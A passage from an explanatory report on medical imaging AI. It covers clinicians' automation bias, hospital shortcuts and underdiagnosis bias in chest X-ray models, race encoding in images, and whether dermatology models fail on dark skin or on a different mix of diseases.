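Deciding before seeing the AI's answer, as doctors are often advised to do, evidently gave radiologists little protection from its errors in an experiment by Pesapane and his colleagues. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane calls this the cheapest protection available. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes how the researchers had six radiologists read 200 mammograms and secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When readers saw the altered advice first, they followed it in 36.1% of cases. When they saw it after their own reading, they changed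 a correct answer to match it in 33.9%. Half the women had cancer and the AI was wrong far more often than a real product would be, so these figures don't predict error rates in practice.

Heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI cut both rates to about 17%, though practice may have helped too, since the readers always saw the heatmaps in the last of three sessions. A larger experiment from 2023 found no such benefit when the AI was biased against a type of patient. The 457 clinicians in it diagnosed patients with breathing failure, and some of the AI's advice came from models trained to be biased, for example by predicting pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The biased advice lowered accuracy by 11.3 points from about 73%, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Heatmaps didn't help, even when they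 plainly highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to population shift because the model's errors fell on a recognisable group, and clinicians still didn't spot the pattern.

Written explanations also have mixed effects. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases with scans, and gave most of them advice from GPT-4, now an old model. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no advice. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis 30% of the time. Those who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses agreed with a wrong top choice 63% to 80% of the time, although doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early.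 GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven cases, depending on the format, so a few hard scans could account for much of the difference.

Citations can make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered written questions about skin disease, then saw an AI's answer with its sources. When the AI was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did.

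Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 study by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with advice they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that readers at every level of experience were about 80% accurate when the advice was correct. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% for inexperienced readers and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

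Doctors trained to evaluate AI output can still be misled by it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Those offered ChatGPT advice with errors in three of six written cases scored 14 points lower than those offered advice without errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

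Time pressure in a clinic can make an AI's errors more harmful. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI. Wrong advice overturned a correct first estimate about 7% of the time. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Doctors may also assess a case correctly and still act on wrong advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, which used written breast-imaging cases, trainees who had graded a case correctly still changed the patient's management to follow a wrong AI estimate 19.4% of the time.

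Clinicians vary in how much they defer to AI. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* found that its participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the wrong recommendations. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists who relied little on AI advice.

Doctors can also be too sceptical of AI. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial with 54,991 women, a panel discussed each mammogram flagged by an AI or by either of two radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the panel recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by one radiologist alone, but only 4.6% of those flagged by the AI alone. Of the women recalled, 3.4% of those flagged by one radiologist had cancer, compared with 22% of those flagged by the AI. Together, these figures imply that about 0.5% of all women flagged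 by one radiologist alone were diagnosed with cancer, compared with about 1% of those flagged by the AI alone. The panel may have missed cancers among the AI flags it dismissed, but only longer follow-up can show how many.

Overall, AI advice improved accuracy in several of these studies. Chanda's physicians went from 70.8% to 82.6%, correcting 110 answers and spoiling 23. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists corrected 477 of 5,264 diagnoses with a model's help, but the model was wrong in only 2.3% of them. A new population could change that balance. Chanda's physicians adopted correct advice 64% of the time when they had been wrong, and gave in to wrong advice 35% of the time when they had been right. The change in accuracy is therefore roughly

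0.64 × P(doctor wrong, AI right) − 0.35 × P(doctor right, AI wrong)

If doctors are right 71% of the time alone and the AI's errors are independent of theirs, the average benefit of using the AI falls to zero when its accuracy drops to about 57%. So a model that is clearly worse than the doctor can still help on average, as long as the doctor is as selective about following its advice as Chanda's physicians were. But doctors who learned to trust a model in a population where it was nearly always right may be much less selective. This calculation also treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad.

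### When the alternative is little or no care

There is a serious argument for using a model that works worse for some groups. Suppose a district has no radiologist, and people there learn they have a certain disease only when they become very ill. A model that catches 90% of cases in the capital catches 75% there. Refusing to use it because of that gap would protect nobody. It would leave the patients the model could have found undiagnosed and put the district even further behind the capital. Human care is unequal too, so it would be odd to demand equal performance from software but not from doctors.

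At 1% prevalence, no screening means 100 missed patients and a total harm of 5,000 on the scale used above. The weaker test reduces that total to 2,240, less than half as much. Some evidence also suggests that AI can make scarce expertise more widely available. Pesapane cites a July 2026 study in which AI assistance brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists.

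It is fair to compare a model with the care people actually get, but almost any test looks better than no care at all. By the same arithmetic, a test that caught only 20 of the 100 ill people would still be slightly better than nothing. Anyone who relies on this argument therefore needs to measure existing care instead of assuming there is none. If a visiting nurse already finds 60 of the 100 ill people and wrongly refers 100 healthy ones, the total harm, counting each missed illness as 50 wrong referrals, is 40 × 50 + 100 = 2,100, and replacing the nurse with the model would make things worse. Using both might be better than using either alone, but only a test of the two together could show that.

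The model's sensitivity also has to be measured on enough ill patients in the district itself, because population shift makes the figure from the capital unreliable. Doctors are biased too, but that alone does not justify using the model. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found larger gaps between groups in a chest X-ray model than in radiologists' readings.

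An alarm helps only if someone can act on it. The weaker test raises 1,065 alarms in the district. If the nearest hospital can examine only 300 of these people, chosen at random, it will find about 21 of the 75 ill people the test flagged. Including those the test missed, 79 ill people go untreated. If each untreated person counts as 50 units of harm and each false alarm as 1 for the worry it causes, even without an appointment, the total is 79 × 50 + 990 = 4,940, almost as bad as no screening. Practical problems can also weaken a test before anyone reads its result, as clinics in Thailand found with a model for eye disease.

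Places with few specialists also tend to have less experienced staff, who can benefit most from a model but are also most at risk of being misled by it. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* cites a Taiwanese study in which the most junior readers improved most with AI, and the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which the least experienced readers were the easiest to mislead. A trial should therefore test the model with the staff who will use it.

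Good accuracy doesn't guarantee that patients benefit. American hospitals widely adopted earlier software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, but Pesapane recalls that later studies of hundreds of thousands of women didn't find the expected benefit. The most convincing evidence would come from introducing the model to districts in random order and comparing how many people in districts with and without it were diagnosed while treatment could still help. If a version retrained on local images is affordable, the trial should include it too, since a district shouldn't be given the worse of two available models just because it is better than no care.

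## Chest X-rays: checking whether a model misses disease more often in some groups

A clinic can weigh the harm of missed disease only if it knows which patients its model fails to diagnose. Researchers have studied this most closely with chest X-rays, because several hospitals have released very large collections, some with each patient's age, sex and race. They began with the simpler question of whether a model that reads X-rays well at one hospital also does so at another.

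### Models that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained and tested models on 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) research hospital, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A model trained on NIH images had an AUROC of 0.750 on new NIH images and 0.695 on images from Mount Sinai. One trained on Mount Sinai images scored 0.802 there and 0.717 at the NIH. Neither did significantly worse on the Indiana images, but these included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a real drop.

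A model trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on a pooled test, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone, about the same as the single-hospital models. The pooled score was so high because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of the NIH ones. A program that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would have scored 0.861. On images from Indiana, where telling those two hospitals apart doesn't help, the joint model scored 0.815.

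A model can use this shortcut only if it can tell the hospitals apart. A separate network identified the correct hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from each of the two. Small metal markers that technicians place on the patient to show left and right were a strong clue, but most other parts of the image could also be used to identify the hospital.

To test whether models use differences in pneumonia rates between hospitals as a shortcut, Zech and colleagues built training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and the same total number of pneumonia cases, varying only how the cases were divided. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the model scored 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana, where it had not trained. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the shortcut raised the pooled score to 0.899 but lowered the Indiana score to 0.641.

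The danger remains even when a model is trained and used in the same hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell with 100% accuracy whether a portable X-ray came from a ward or the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one type of scanner stored its images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

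Some shortcuts would go undetected even in a test at another hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" also show a tube. A model that has learned to detect the tube will do well wherever doctors use tubes, but it will miss patients who have not been treated yet.

Later work suggests that these problems persist. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that a standard network can still identify which dataset an X-ray came from almost perfectly. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) found that a model for detecting COVID-19 scored 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another from the same institution. The second set ran almost a year later than the first, so the patient population may change even when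 a model is used only at its original hospital.

### Counting the ill people a model calls healthy

A model that relies on cues specific to one hospital can harm any patient at a new one. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested whether models make more errors on some groups of patients than on others. They trained the same type of network on each of three collections (MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford and ChestX-ray14 from the NIH) and on all three combined, a total of 707,626 images from 129,819 patients.

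The study concentrates on a label called "no finding", which applies when an X-ray shows none of the listed diseases. A positive answer here means that the patient seems healthy, so a false positive is an ill person whom the model has declared healthy. This reverses the usual meaning, in which a false positive is a false alarm. For a group g,

underdiagnosis rate = P(model outputs "no finding" ∣ patient belongs to g and has a disease)

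This is the group's false-negative rate for disease in general.

In the Boston data, the models missed disease more often in women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. The rate was often higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups. For example, it was higher for Hispanic women than for White women. The same groups tended to have lower rates of the opposite error, in which the model flags a healthy person as ill. Random noise would have raised both kinds of error, so the models were biased towards labelling these patients healthy.

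The NIH data showed a different pattern, with the highest rates of missed disease among men and patients over 80. There were few relevant images of people over 80, and the NIH hospital admits only patients with illnesses its scientists are studying. The dataset's "no finding" label also covers a different set of diseases. Still, the exception is a reason not to assume that a model will miss disease in the same groups elsewhere as it does in Boston.

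The choice of measure matters too. Among patients the models declared healthy, women were less likely than men to be ill, and young patients were less likely than old ones. Fewer young patients are ill, so a clean result is more likely to be right for them, but those who are ill are more likely than older ill patients to be declared healthy. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues treat these missed cases as the main concern because the patients may go without treatment, which seems right for a model used to decide who sees a doctor first.

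### Is the gap in the model or in the data?

*Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker, 2022) gives three arguments that the experiment can't show whether the models are biased.

The first explanation is that the groups differ in age and in how common disease is, while the study used one decision threshold for everyone. At Stanford, "no finding" applied to 7% of White women over 40 and 15% of those under 40. For Black women, the figures were 9% and 21%. If an X-ray is ambiguous, the model might rely on how common "no finding" is among patients who look about the same age. It would then estimate a 7% chance of "no finding" for a White woman over 40 and a 15% chance for a younger one. With a threshold of 10%, it would clear the younger woman but not the older one, even if both were ill and doctors had labelled every X-ray correctly.

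The second objection is that the labels used to score the model can be wrong. Suppose 100 people in a group are ill, but doctors missed the disease in 20 of them and recorded "no finding". A perfect model would flag all 100 and be scored as wrong on those 20. A model that had learned to repeat the doctors' mistakes would miss the same 20 and be scored as right on them. Randomly splitting a dataset into training and test images puts the same kind of labelling errors in both, so the test can make a fair model look biased or hide a real bias.

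The labels are also noisy. Software extracted most of them from radiologists' written reports. When other researchers compared some of the Stanford labels with radiologists' annotations, the "no finding" label had an F1 score of only 0.76, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of "no finding" labels that were correct with the share of X-rays with no finding that were given that label.

*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) found that radiologists disagreed about labels in the Stanford data at similar rates across groups, with a larger difference only for age. It concluded that label noise probably isn't a major cause of the gaps. But disagreement rates can't reveal a mistake that all the radiologists make, such as a shared tendency to overlook the same disease in young women.

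Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) published a second critique, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues published a reply to Bernhardt's group, but their original paper had already addressed two of the critics' points. It accepts that the labels come from clinical records and may contain doctors' biases. On prevalence, it argues that a model that misses disease more often in one group puts that group at a disadvantage, whatever the cause.

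That is true for the patient, but the cause still matters to anyone who wants to fix the model, because differences in age or prevalence are much easier to correct than wrong labels.

*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021) tested the first objection. Three of the four researchers are the critics who raised it. They trained a similar model on Boston and Stanford images and set each threshold to give a 20% false-positive rate across all patients. They then drew new test sets in which the racial groups had similar ages and rates of disease. The table shows the share of ill patients the models missed before and after this matching. Pleural effusion is fluid around the lungs.

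| Missed disease | White | Black | White, matched | Black, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any disease, Boston | 19% | 25% | 20% | 21% |
| Any disease, Stanford | 20% | 23% | 20% | 20% |
| Pleural effusion, Boston | 16% | 21% | 15% | 20% |
| Pleural effusion, Stanford | 23% | 29% | 22% | 28% |

Matching almost removed the racial gap for "no finding", which supports the critics, but it did not narrow the gap for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). Even when the groups were comparable, the models missed effusions five or six percentage points more often in Black patients.

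Part of the effusion gap comes from the shared threshold. In the matched Boston data, the model distinguished patients with effusion from those without it at least as well among Black patients as among White patients, with AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.89. It also raised fewer false alarms for Black patients, 16% against 22%. So it was generally giving Black patients lower scores, and a lower threshold for them would have detected more of their effusions but raised more false alarms. At Stanford, the model also distinguished effusion slightly less well among Black patients, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.87, which changing the threshold cannot fix.

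Matching can't correct wrong labels, and it can explain a gap between groups but not remove it. If a hospital's Black patients are younger, and the model too often labels ill young people as healthy, more of the hospital's ill Black patients will still go home untreated.

### Reading race from an X-ray

A model can treat racial groups differently only if the images contain information about race or something correlated with it. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that X-rays do contain such information, although radiologists had widely assumed they contained almost none. Networks trained to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays reached AUROCs between 0.94 and 0.99. They also worked on X-rays from other hospitals. A network trained in Boston scored 0.96 for Black patients at Stanford and 0.98 at Emory University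 in Atlanta. Networks could also predict race from CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of the hand and neck.

The researchers tried to find the source of the signal. Body mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, and the patients' disease labels gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and build together reached about 0.65. Clipping the brightest parts of the image, which should hide most information about bone density, left the AUROC at about 0.96. The network usually did nearly as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole. It still worked when the researchers kept only the finest detail, which left pictures that radiologists couldn't recognise as X-rays.

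Models don't predict race equally well from every kind of medical image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes models trained on ultrasound videos of the heart, which predicted age and sex well at other institutions but not race. Its experiments suggest that the models predicted race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups in large samples. Heart ultrasound may contain less information about race than X-rays do, so this doesn't overturn the X-ray result, but it shows that the result can't be assumed to hold for all medical images.

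None of this shows that a model uses race when detecting disease. Gichoya and colleagues note that their study established no new differences in accuracy. They also say that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes, but their experiments don't test that.

Glocker and colleagues examined a method that researchers often use to support the claim. Researchers freeze a model trained to detect disease, then train a new last layer to predict race from the model's features. On Stanford images, this gave an AUROC of 0.78 for Black patients. But a network trained only on ImageNet's everyday photographs, with no X-rays, also gave 0.78, and even a network with random, untrained weights reached 0.67. A high score therefore shows that the features contain some information about race, but it shows very little about how the model diagnoses disease.

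Suppose a model calculates a disease score w·f(x) from the features f(x) of an X-ray x, using weights w. If a difference in race shifts the features by v, the score changes by w·v. This change is zero when w is at right angles to v. In that case, race has no effect on the diagnosis, even if another classifier could easily predict race from the same features. In Glocker and colleagues' model, the direction that best separated ill from healthy patients showed little difference between racial groups, but the outputs for pleural effusion were shifted for Black patients. They found no strong evidence that the model used race, but couldn't rule it out.

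The best evidence that encoding group membership can do harm comes from an experiment in which Jones and Glocker created the bias themselves. In several collections of medical images, they labelled a random 25% of the ill people in one group as healthy. They then trained disease models on these labels and tested them on the correct ones. Where a network could not easily tell the two groups apart (an AUROC below 0.9), the false labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy, because the models could still learn what the disease looked like from the other group. As the groups became easier to tell apart, the models lost more accuracy on the mislabelled group.

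So bad labels for a group seem able to harm that group in particular because the model can recognise it. By Gichoya's figures, racial groups on chest X-rays are well above the 0.9 level. The public collections are poorly suited to showing whether real doctors mislabel one group's X-rays often enough to cause comparable damage.

A model can infer a patient's race from a chest X-ray even if the patient's record omits it. Removing information about race from the model's features is a possible fix, but it has drawbacks.

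### A model that never saw a disease label

The studies so far involve models that learned from disease labels, which may contain doctors' mistakes. CheXzero is instead a version of CLIP trained further on Boston X-rays and their written reports. To check an X-ray for pneumonia, a user gives it the captions "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia". In principle, such a model might inherit less bias from labels, although doctors also wrote the reports.

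Yang and colleagues tested CheXzero on the three American collections and on two from abroad, PadChest from Spain and VinDr-CXR from Vietnam. Their most informative test used 666 images from Stanford with reference diagnoses by radiologists. Three other board-certified radiologists had also read these images. CheXzero had an AUROC of 0.917 for an enlarged mediastinum (the space between the lungs that holds the heart), 0.938 for pleural effusion and 0.919 for lung opacity, a cloudy area that can indicate pneumonia. Overall, it did about as well as the three radiologists or better.

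For all three findings, CheXzero's rates of missed disease differed more between men and women, younger and older patients, and Black and White patients than the radiologists' did. The gap was especially large between White men and Black women. A second vision-language model, KAD, gave similar results.

Comparing the model with radiologists on the same images answers part of the criticism by Bernhardt's group. If the ill patients in one group had fainter signs of disease, radiologists should miss them more often too. The reference diagnoses also came from radiologists instead of software. So the result is better evidence of a fault in the model than a gap between groups in its miss rate would be alone.

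The result isn't conclusive, because the groups are small. Black patients make up about 5% of the full Stanford collection. If the 666 images have a similar mix, about 36 show Black patients, perhaps half of them women, and only some of those have any given disease. In a group of ten ill people, one extra missed case raises the miss rate by ten percentage points. The paper reports p-values as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶, but there are too few patients to justify them. They probably come from comparing 1,000 random resamples of the same images, a method in which drawing more resamples produces smaller p-values.

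The threshold for flagging disease is another difficulty, because a different threshold could change the gap between groups even with the same model. Yang and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised sensitivity + specificity − 1 on a separate set of images, and applied it to everyone. Radiologists have no numerical threshold, and if they flag disease more readily than the model does, they will miss fewer people in every group, which limits how large the gap can be.

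On the Boston images, CheXzero missed disease in young women about 20 percentage points more often than in women over 80. It also missed disease more often in Black patients, and more often still in Black women. The reported group sizes match the whole Boston collection, which supplied CheXzero's training images, so the test may have included patients the model was trained on. As in the earlier studies, the gap could also reflect differences in age and prevalence, and the researchers found that prevalence differed significantly between the groups.

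They could test far more conditions with the Spanish collection, and chose 48 findings that each had more than 100 cases and that CheXzero could detect reasonably well. The share of cases it missed differed by more than 5 percentage points between men and women for 31 findings, and by more than 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 for 45 findings.

Some of this is probably chance. If a model truly misses 25% of cases in both sexes, the measured gap for a finding with 100 cases, half of them women, will still exceed 5 points about 56% of the time. With 1,000 cases, this happens about 7% of the time. The count of 31 is therefore good evidence of real gaps only if many of the findings had far more than 100 cases.

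The largest gap between the sexes was 24.1 points, for "multiple nodules", which had 102 cases. The paper gives a 95% interval of 22.5 to 26.0. By the usual formula, and with equal numbers of men and women, the interval should extend roughly 17 points on either side. For tracheostomy tubes, which help patients breathe through an opening in the neck, the age gap was 100 points. The model must have missed every tube in one age group and none in the other, which is much easier if one group contains only a few people. (A tube isn't a disease either, and staff already know it is there.)

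To see how much CheXzero encodes about patients, the researchers trained a logistic regression on the model's frozen features from 480 Boston images, balanced by sex, age and race. The regression identified women with an AUROC of 0.92, patients aged 18 to 40 with 0.94 and Black patients with 0.78. Three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience, did little better than guessing on race. But unlike the regression, which had learned from labelled examples, they had no practice at the task. Glocker's group also got 0.78 from a network trained on everyday photographs, so the score can't show that CheXzero uses race to diagnose disease.

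Learning without disease labels did not make CheXzero reliably fairer either. In Boston, it was about as accurate at recognising "no finding" as an ordinary network trained on such labels (AUROC 0.85 against 0.84), and it had smaller gaps between groups. On the collections from other hospitals, the ordinary network generally had smaller gaps, so a developer who had checked for fairness only in Boston would have picked the model that was usually less fair elsewhere.

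### What a hospital should compare

Newer studies focus more on the threshold. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) compares groups within the same hospital, age band and X-ray view, using several image encoders, and concludes that the differences arise at the shared decision threshold. It also describes a study in which William Lotter reduced a racial gap in underdiagnosis by setting a separate threshold for each X-ray view. This remedy is attractive because the hospital always knows the view and doesn't need to ask about race.

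Setting thresholds by race is harder to justify. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that people describe their race inconsistently, that thresholds for small groups are unreliable because they rest on little data, and that each added trait multiplies the number of thresholds. With two sexes, five age bands and five racial categories, a hospital would need 50 thresholds.

A hospital should also repeat the comparison when it changes how it produces images. More than 80 devices cleared for sale in the United States use AI to clean up noisy scans, according to Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness*. They added realistic noise to Stanford X-rays, cleaned them with three types of AI, and ran a diagnostic model on the results. The model's average AUROC changed by only about one percentage point. But of 36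 combinations of disease and cleaning method, eight showed a significantly larger gap between men and women, and none a smaller one. The gap between age groups grew in four combinations and shrank in eight.

Most of these changes were small compared with the gaps the diagnostic models already had. The main analysis found no significant change for race, but its error bars were large, and some changes did appear when the researchers left out the smallest groups.

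Small groups are an even bigger problem with rare diseases, since a group may include only a handful of cases. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026) therefore proposes reporting the share of rare findings that a model misses in its worst-served group, alongside the overall share. The study applies this to the Boston data by sex, age, race and insurance, but the Vietnamese collection has no data on race or insurance. A hospital in Hanoi might learn more from comparing patients from the city with patients from remote villages than from using American categories, but it can do so only if it records where patients live.

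## Skin images: separating skin tone from the mix of diseases

A skin model trained on the usual archives has learned mainly from images of moles and skin cancers on light skin. Patients at a clinic in Malawi would have darker skin, but also different diseases, such as scabies and fungal infections. If the model did badly there, either difference could be the reason, and the remedy depends on which, because adding pictures of melanoma on dark skin wouldn't teach the model to recognize scabies.

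### The case for skin tone

Dark skin is rare in public dermatology image collections. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2026) pooled 29 of them, with more than 1.1 million images, and estimates that the two darkest types on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, V and VI, make up 5.8% of the images but 43.8% of dermatology visits worldwide. Few of the images had a recorded skin type, so a model predicted the rest. In a check on 150 cases, five dermatologists agreed with the model more than with each other.

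*Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) showed that models do worse on patients with dark skin. Until then, no public test set had biopsy-proven cancers on dark skin. The paper's Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI) collection has 656 photographs of lesions that Stanford clinics biopsied between 2010 and 2020. Of these, 208 show light skin (Fitzpatrick types I and II), including 49 cancers, and 207 show dark skin (types V and VI), including 48 cancers. The researchers paired each lesion on dark skin with one on light skin, matching the diagnosis and the patient's sex and age as closely as they could.

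They tested three published models. ModelDerm was trained on images of white and Asian patients, and the other two mostly on images of white patients. One of those two, HAM10000, is named after its training set, which contains only dermoscopic images, close-ups taken through a magnifying instrument. The table gives each model's AUROC.

| Model | Original test | All of DDI | Light skin | Dark skin | Light, after fine-tuning | Dark, after fine-tuning |
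|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.55 | – | – |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| HAM10000 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

DeepDerm was no better than guessing on dark skin. At its usual decision threshold, it flagged 23% of the cancers and 32% of the harmless lesions.

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new examples, closed the gap. The researchers fine-tuned two of the models on 60% of the DDI images and tested them on another 20%, repeating this with 20 random splits. They couldn't retrain ModelDerm because they could reach it only through a website. They also tried three training methods meant to make a model perform more evenly across groups, but without new images, DeepDerm still scored between 0.45 and 0.50 on dark skin.

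Besides dark skin, the new pictures gave the models examples of DDI's diseases and its phone photographs. DeepDerm also gained 11 points on light skin, so a lack of dark skin in the training data may not be what caused the gap. A cleaner experiment would fine-tune the models only on DDI's light-skin images and test them on the dark-skin ones. If the gap still closed, the lack of dark skin was not the main cause.

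Other studies report gaps in the same direction. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* pooled 18 studies and found that accuracy tended to be higher on skin types I to III than on types IV to VI. But if the patients in the two groups also had different diseases, pooling the studies can't show why accuracy differed.

### Rare cancers in the dark-skin group

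DDI also has this problem, despite the matching. Of the 49 cancers on light skin, 42 were common types such as melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, compared with 16 of the 48 on dark skin. The rare types in the collection include mycosis fungoides, a lymphoma that can look like eczema.

When Daneshjou and colleagues left out the uncommon diseases, the gap disappeared for ModelDerm (0.68 on light skin and 0.70 on dark) and for three dermatologists who had judged the same photographs (0.80 and 0.81). DeepDerm still scored lower on dark skin (0.64 and 0.55), as did the HAM10000 model (0.75 and 0.62). These figures are very uncertain because only 16 cancers were left on dark skin. The interval for the HAM10000 model on dark skin runs from 0.47 to 0.77.

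The published sensitivities allow a rough split of the gap into two parts. On light skin, the dermatologists caught 39 of the 42 common cancers and 2 of the 7 rare ones. If they were equally good on dark skin, they should have caught

16 × 39/42 + 32 × 2/7 ≈ 24

of the 48 cancers there. They caught 19. Had the mix of cancers been the same as on light skin as well, they would have caught about 40. So the mix accounts for 16 of the 21 missing cancers, and skin tone, or something else that goes with it, for the other 5. (The text of the paper gives the dermatologists' sensitivity as 72% on light skin and 59% on dark, but its p-value fits only the 84% and 40% in its table, which are used here.)

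| Cancers caught out of 48 on dark skin | If nothing differed from light skin | If only the mix of cancers differed | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three dermatologists | 40 | 24 | 19 |
| ModelDerm | 20 | 12 | 6 |
| DeepDerm | 33 | 30 | 11 |

The mix explains most of the dermatologists' shortfall, about half of ModelDerm's and very little of DeepDerm's. Since the calculation leans on seven rare cancers on light skin, nobody should take the exact numbers seriously. It does suggest that both explanations are partly right, and that the balance differs from one model to another. (The HAM10000 model is missing from the table because, at its original threshold, it called almost every lesion harmless.)

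### The case for the mix of diseases

*Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2025) tested a Google model on patients from 22 clinics around San Francisco. The model takes up to six photographs and the answers to 25 questions, and ranks 419 conditions. An answer counted as right if the model's top three conditions included the leading diagnosis from a panel of dermatologists. Accuracy was 82.6% on new cases from the model's usual sources, 73.6% on the clinics' own photographs and 70.7% on photographs that patients had taken.

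The researchers ran a regression, which estimates the influence of many factors at once. They found a link between the model's errors and the category of disease, but none with age, sex or Fitzpatrick type. Infections such as shingles and ringworm were more common in the clinics than in the training data. When the researchers resampled the clinic cases so that each category was as common as in the training data, accuracy on the clinics' photographs rose to 83.6%, which recovered the whole drop. Accuracy on the patients' photographs rose to 79.1%, which recovered most of the drop there.

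The result is weaker in the other direction. Redrawing the model's usual kind of case in the clinics' proportions lowered accuracy from 82.6% to 78.9%, less than half the drop seen in the clinics. Perhaps this is because the matching used only 11 broad categories, and the infections in a clinic may be harder to recognise than those in the training data.

Retraining provided better evidence. Adding a random fifth of the clinic cases to the training data raised accuracy on the clinics' photographs from 72.6% to only 74.2%. Adding a fifth of the cases, chosen to favour conditions scarce in the original data, raised it to 83.7%. Both sets came from the same clinics, so the choice of diseases probably explains the larger gain.

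The study is much weaker on skin tone. Only 63 patients had a recorded skin type of V or VI, and 536 had no recorded type at all. At an accuracy of about 72%, an estimate from 63 patients has a margin of error of 11 points either way, so the study could easily miss a large gap in accuracy between skin types. Dermatologists also made the reference diagnoses from photographs, so, as with the chest X-ray labels, the test can't detect mistakes that the model shares with doctors.

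### Four models and two tests

*Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues, September 2026) tries to measure the effects of both skin tone and disease mix using public data. It compares a network trained on 35,346 dermoscopic images to recognise skin cancers with three more general models. DermLIP and MONET were trained on skin images paired with text, and DINOv3, the encoder from the household-goods tests, was trained on everyday pictures.

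They used frozen features, as in the tests for race on chest X-rays. Each network stayed unchanged, and only a simple classifier on top learned to name the conditions. The scores are low because they measure how well a network can already tell the conditions apart, not how well it could after further training.

The scores are balanced accuracies, meaning the share of correct answers in each category, averaged over the categories. If 90 of 100 patients have eczema and 10 have scabies, a program that always answers "eczema" has an accuracy of 90% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

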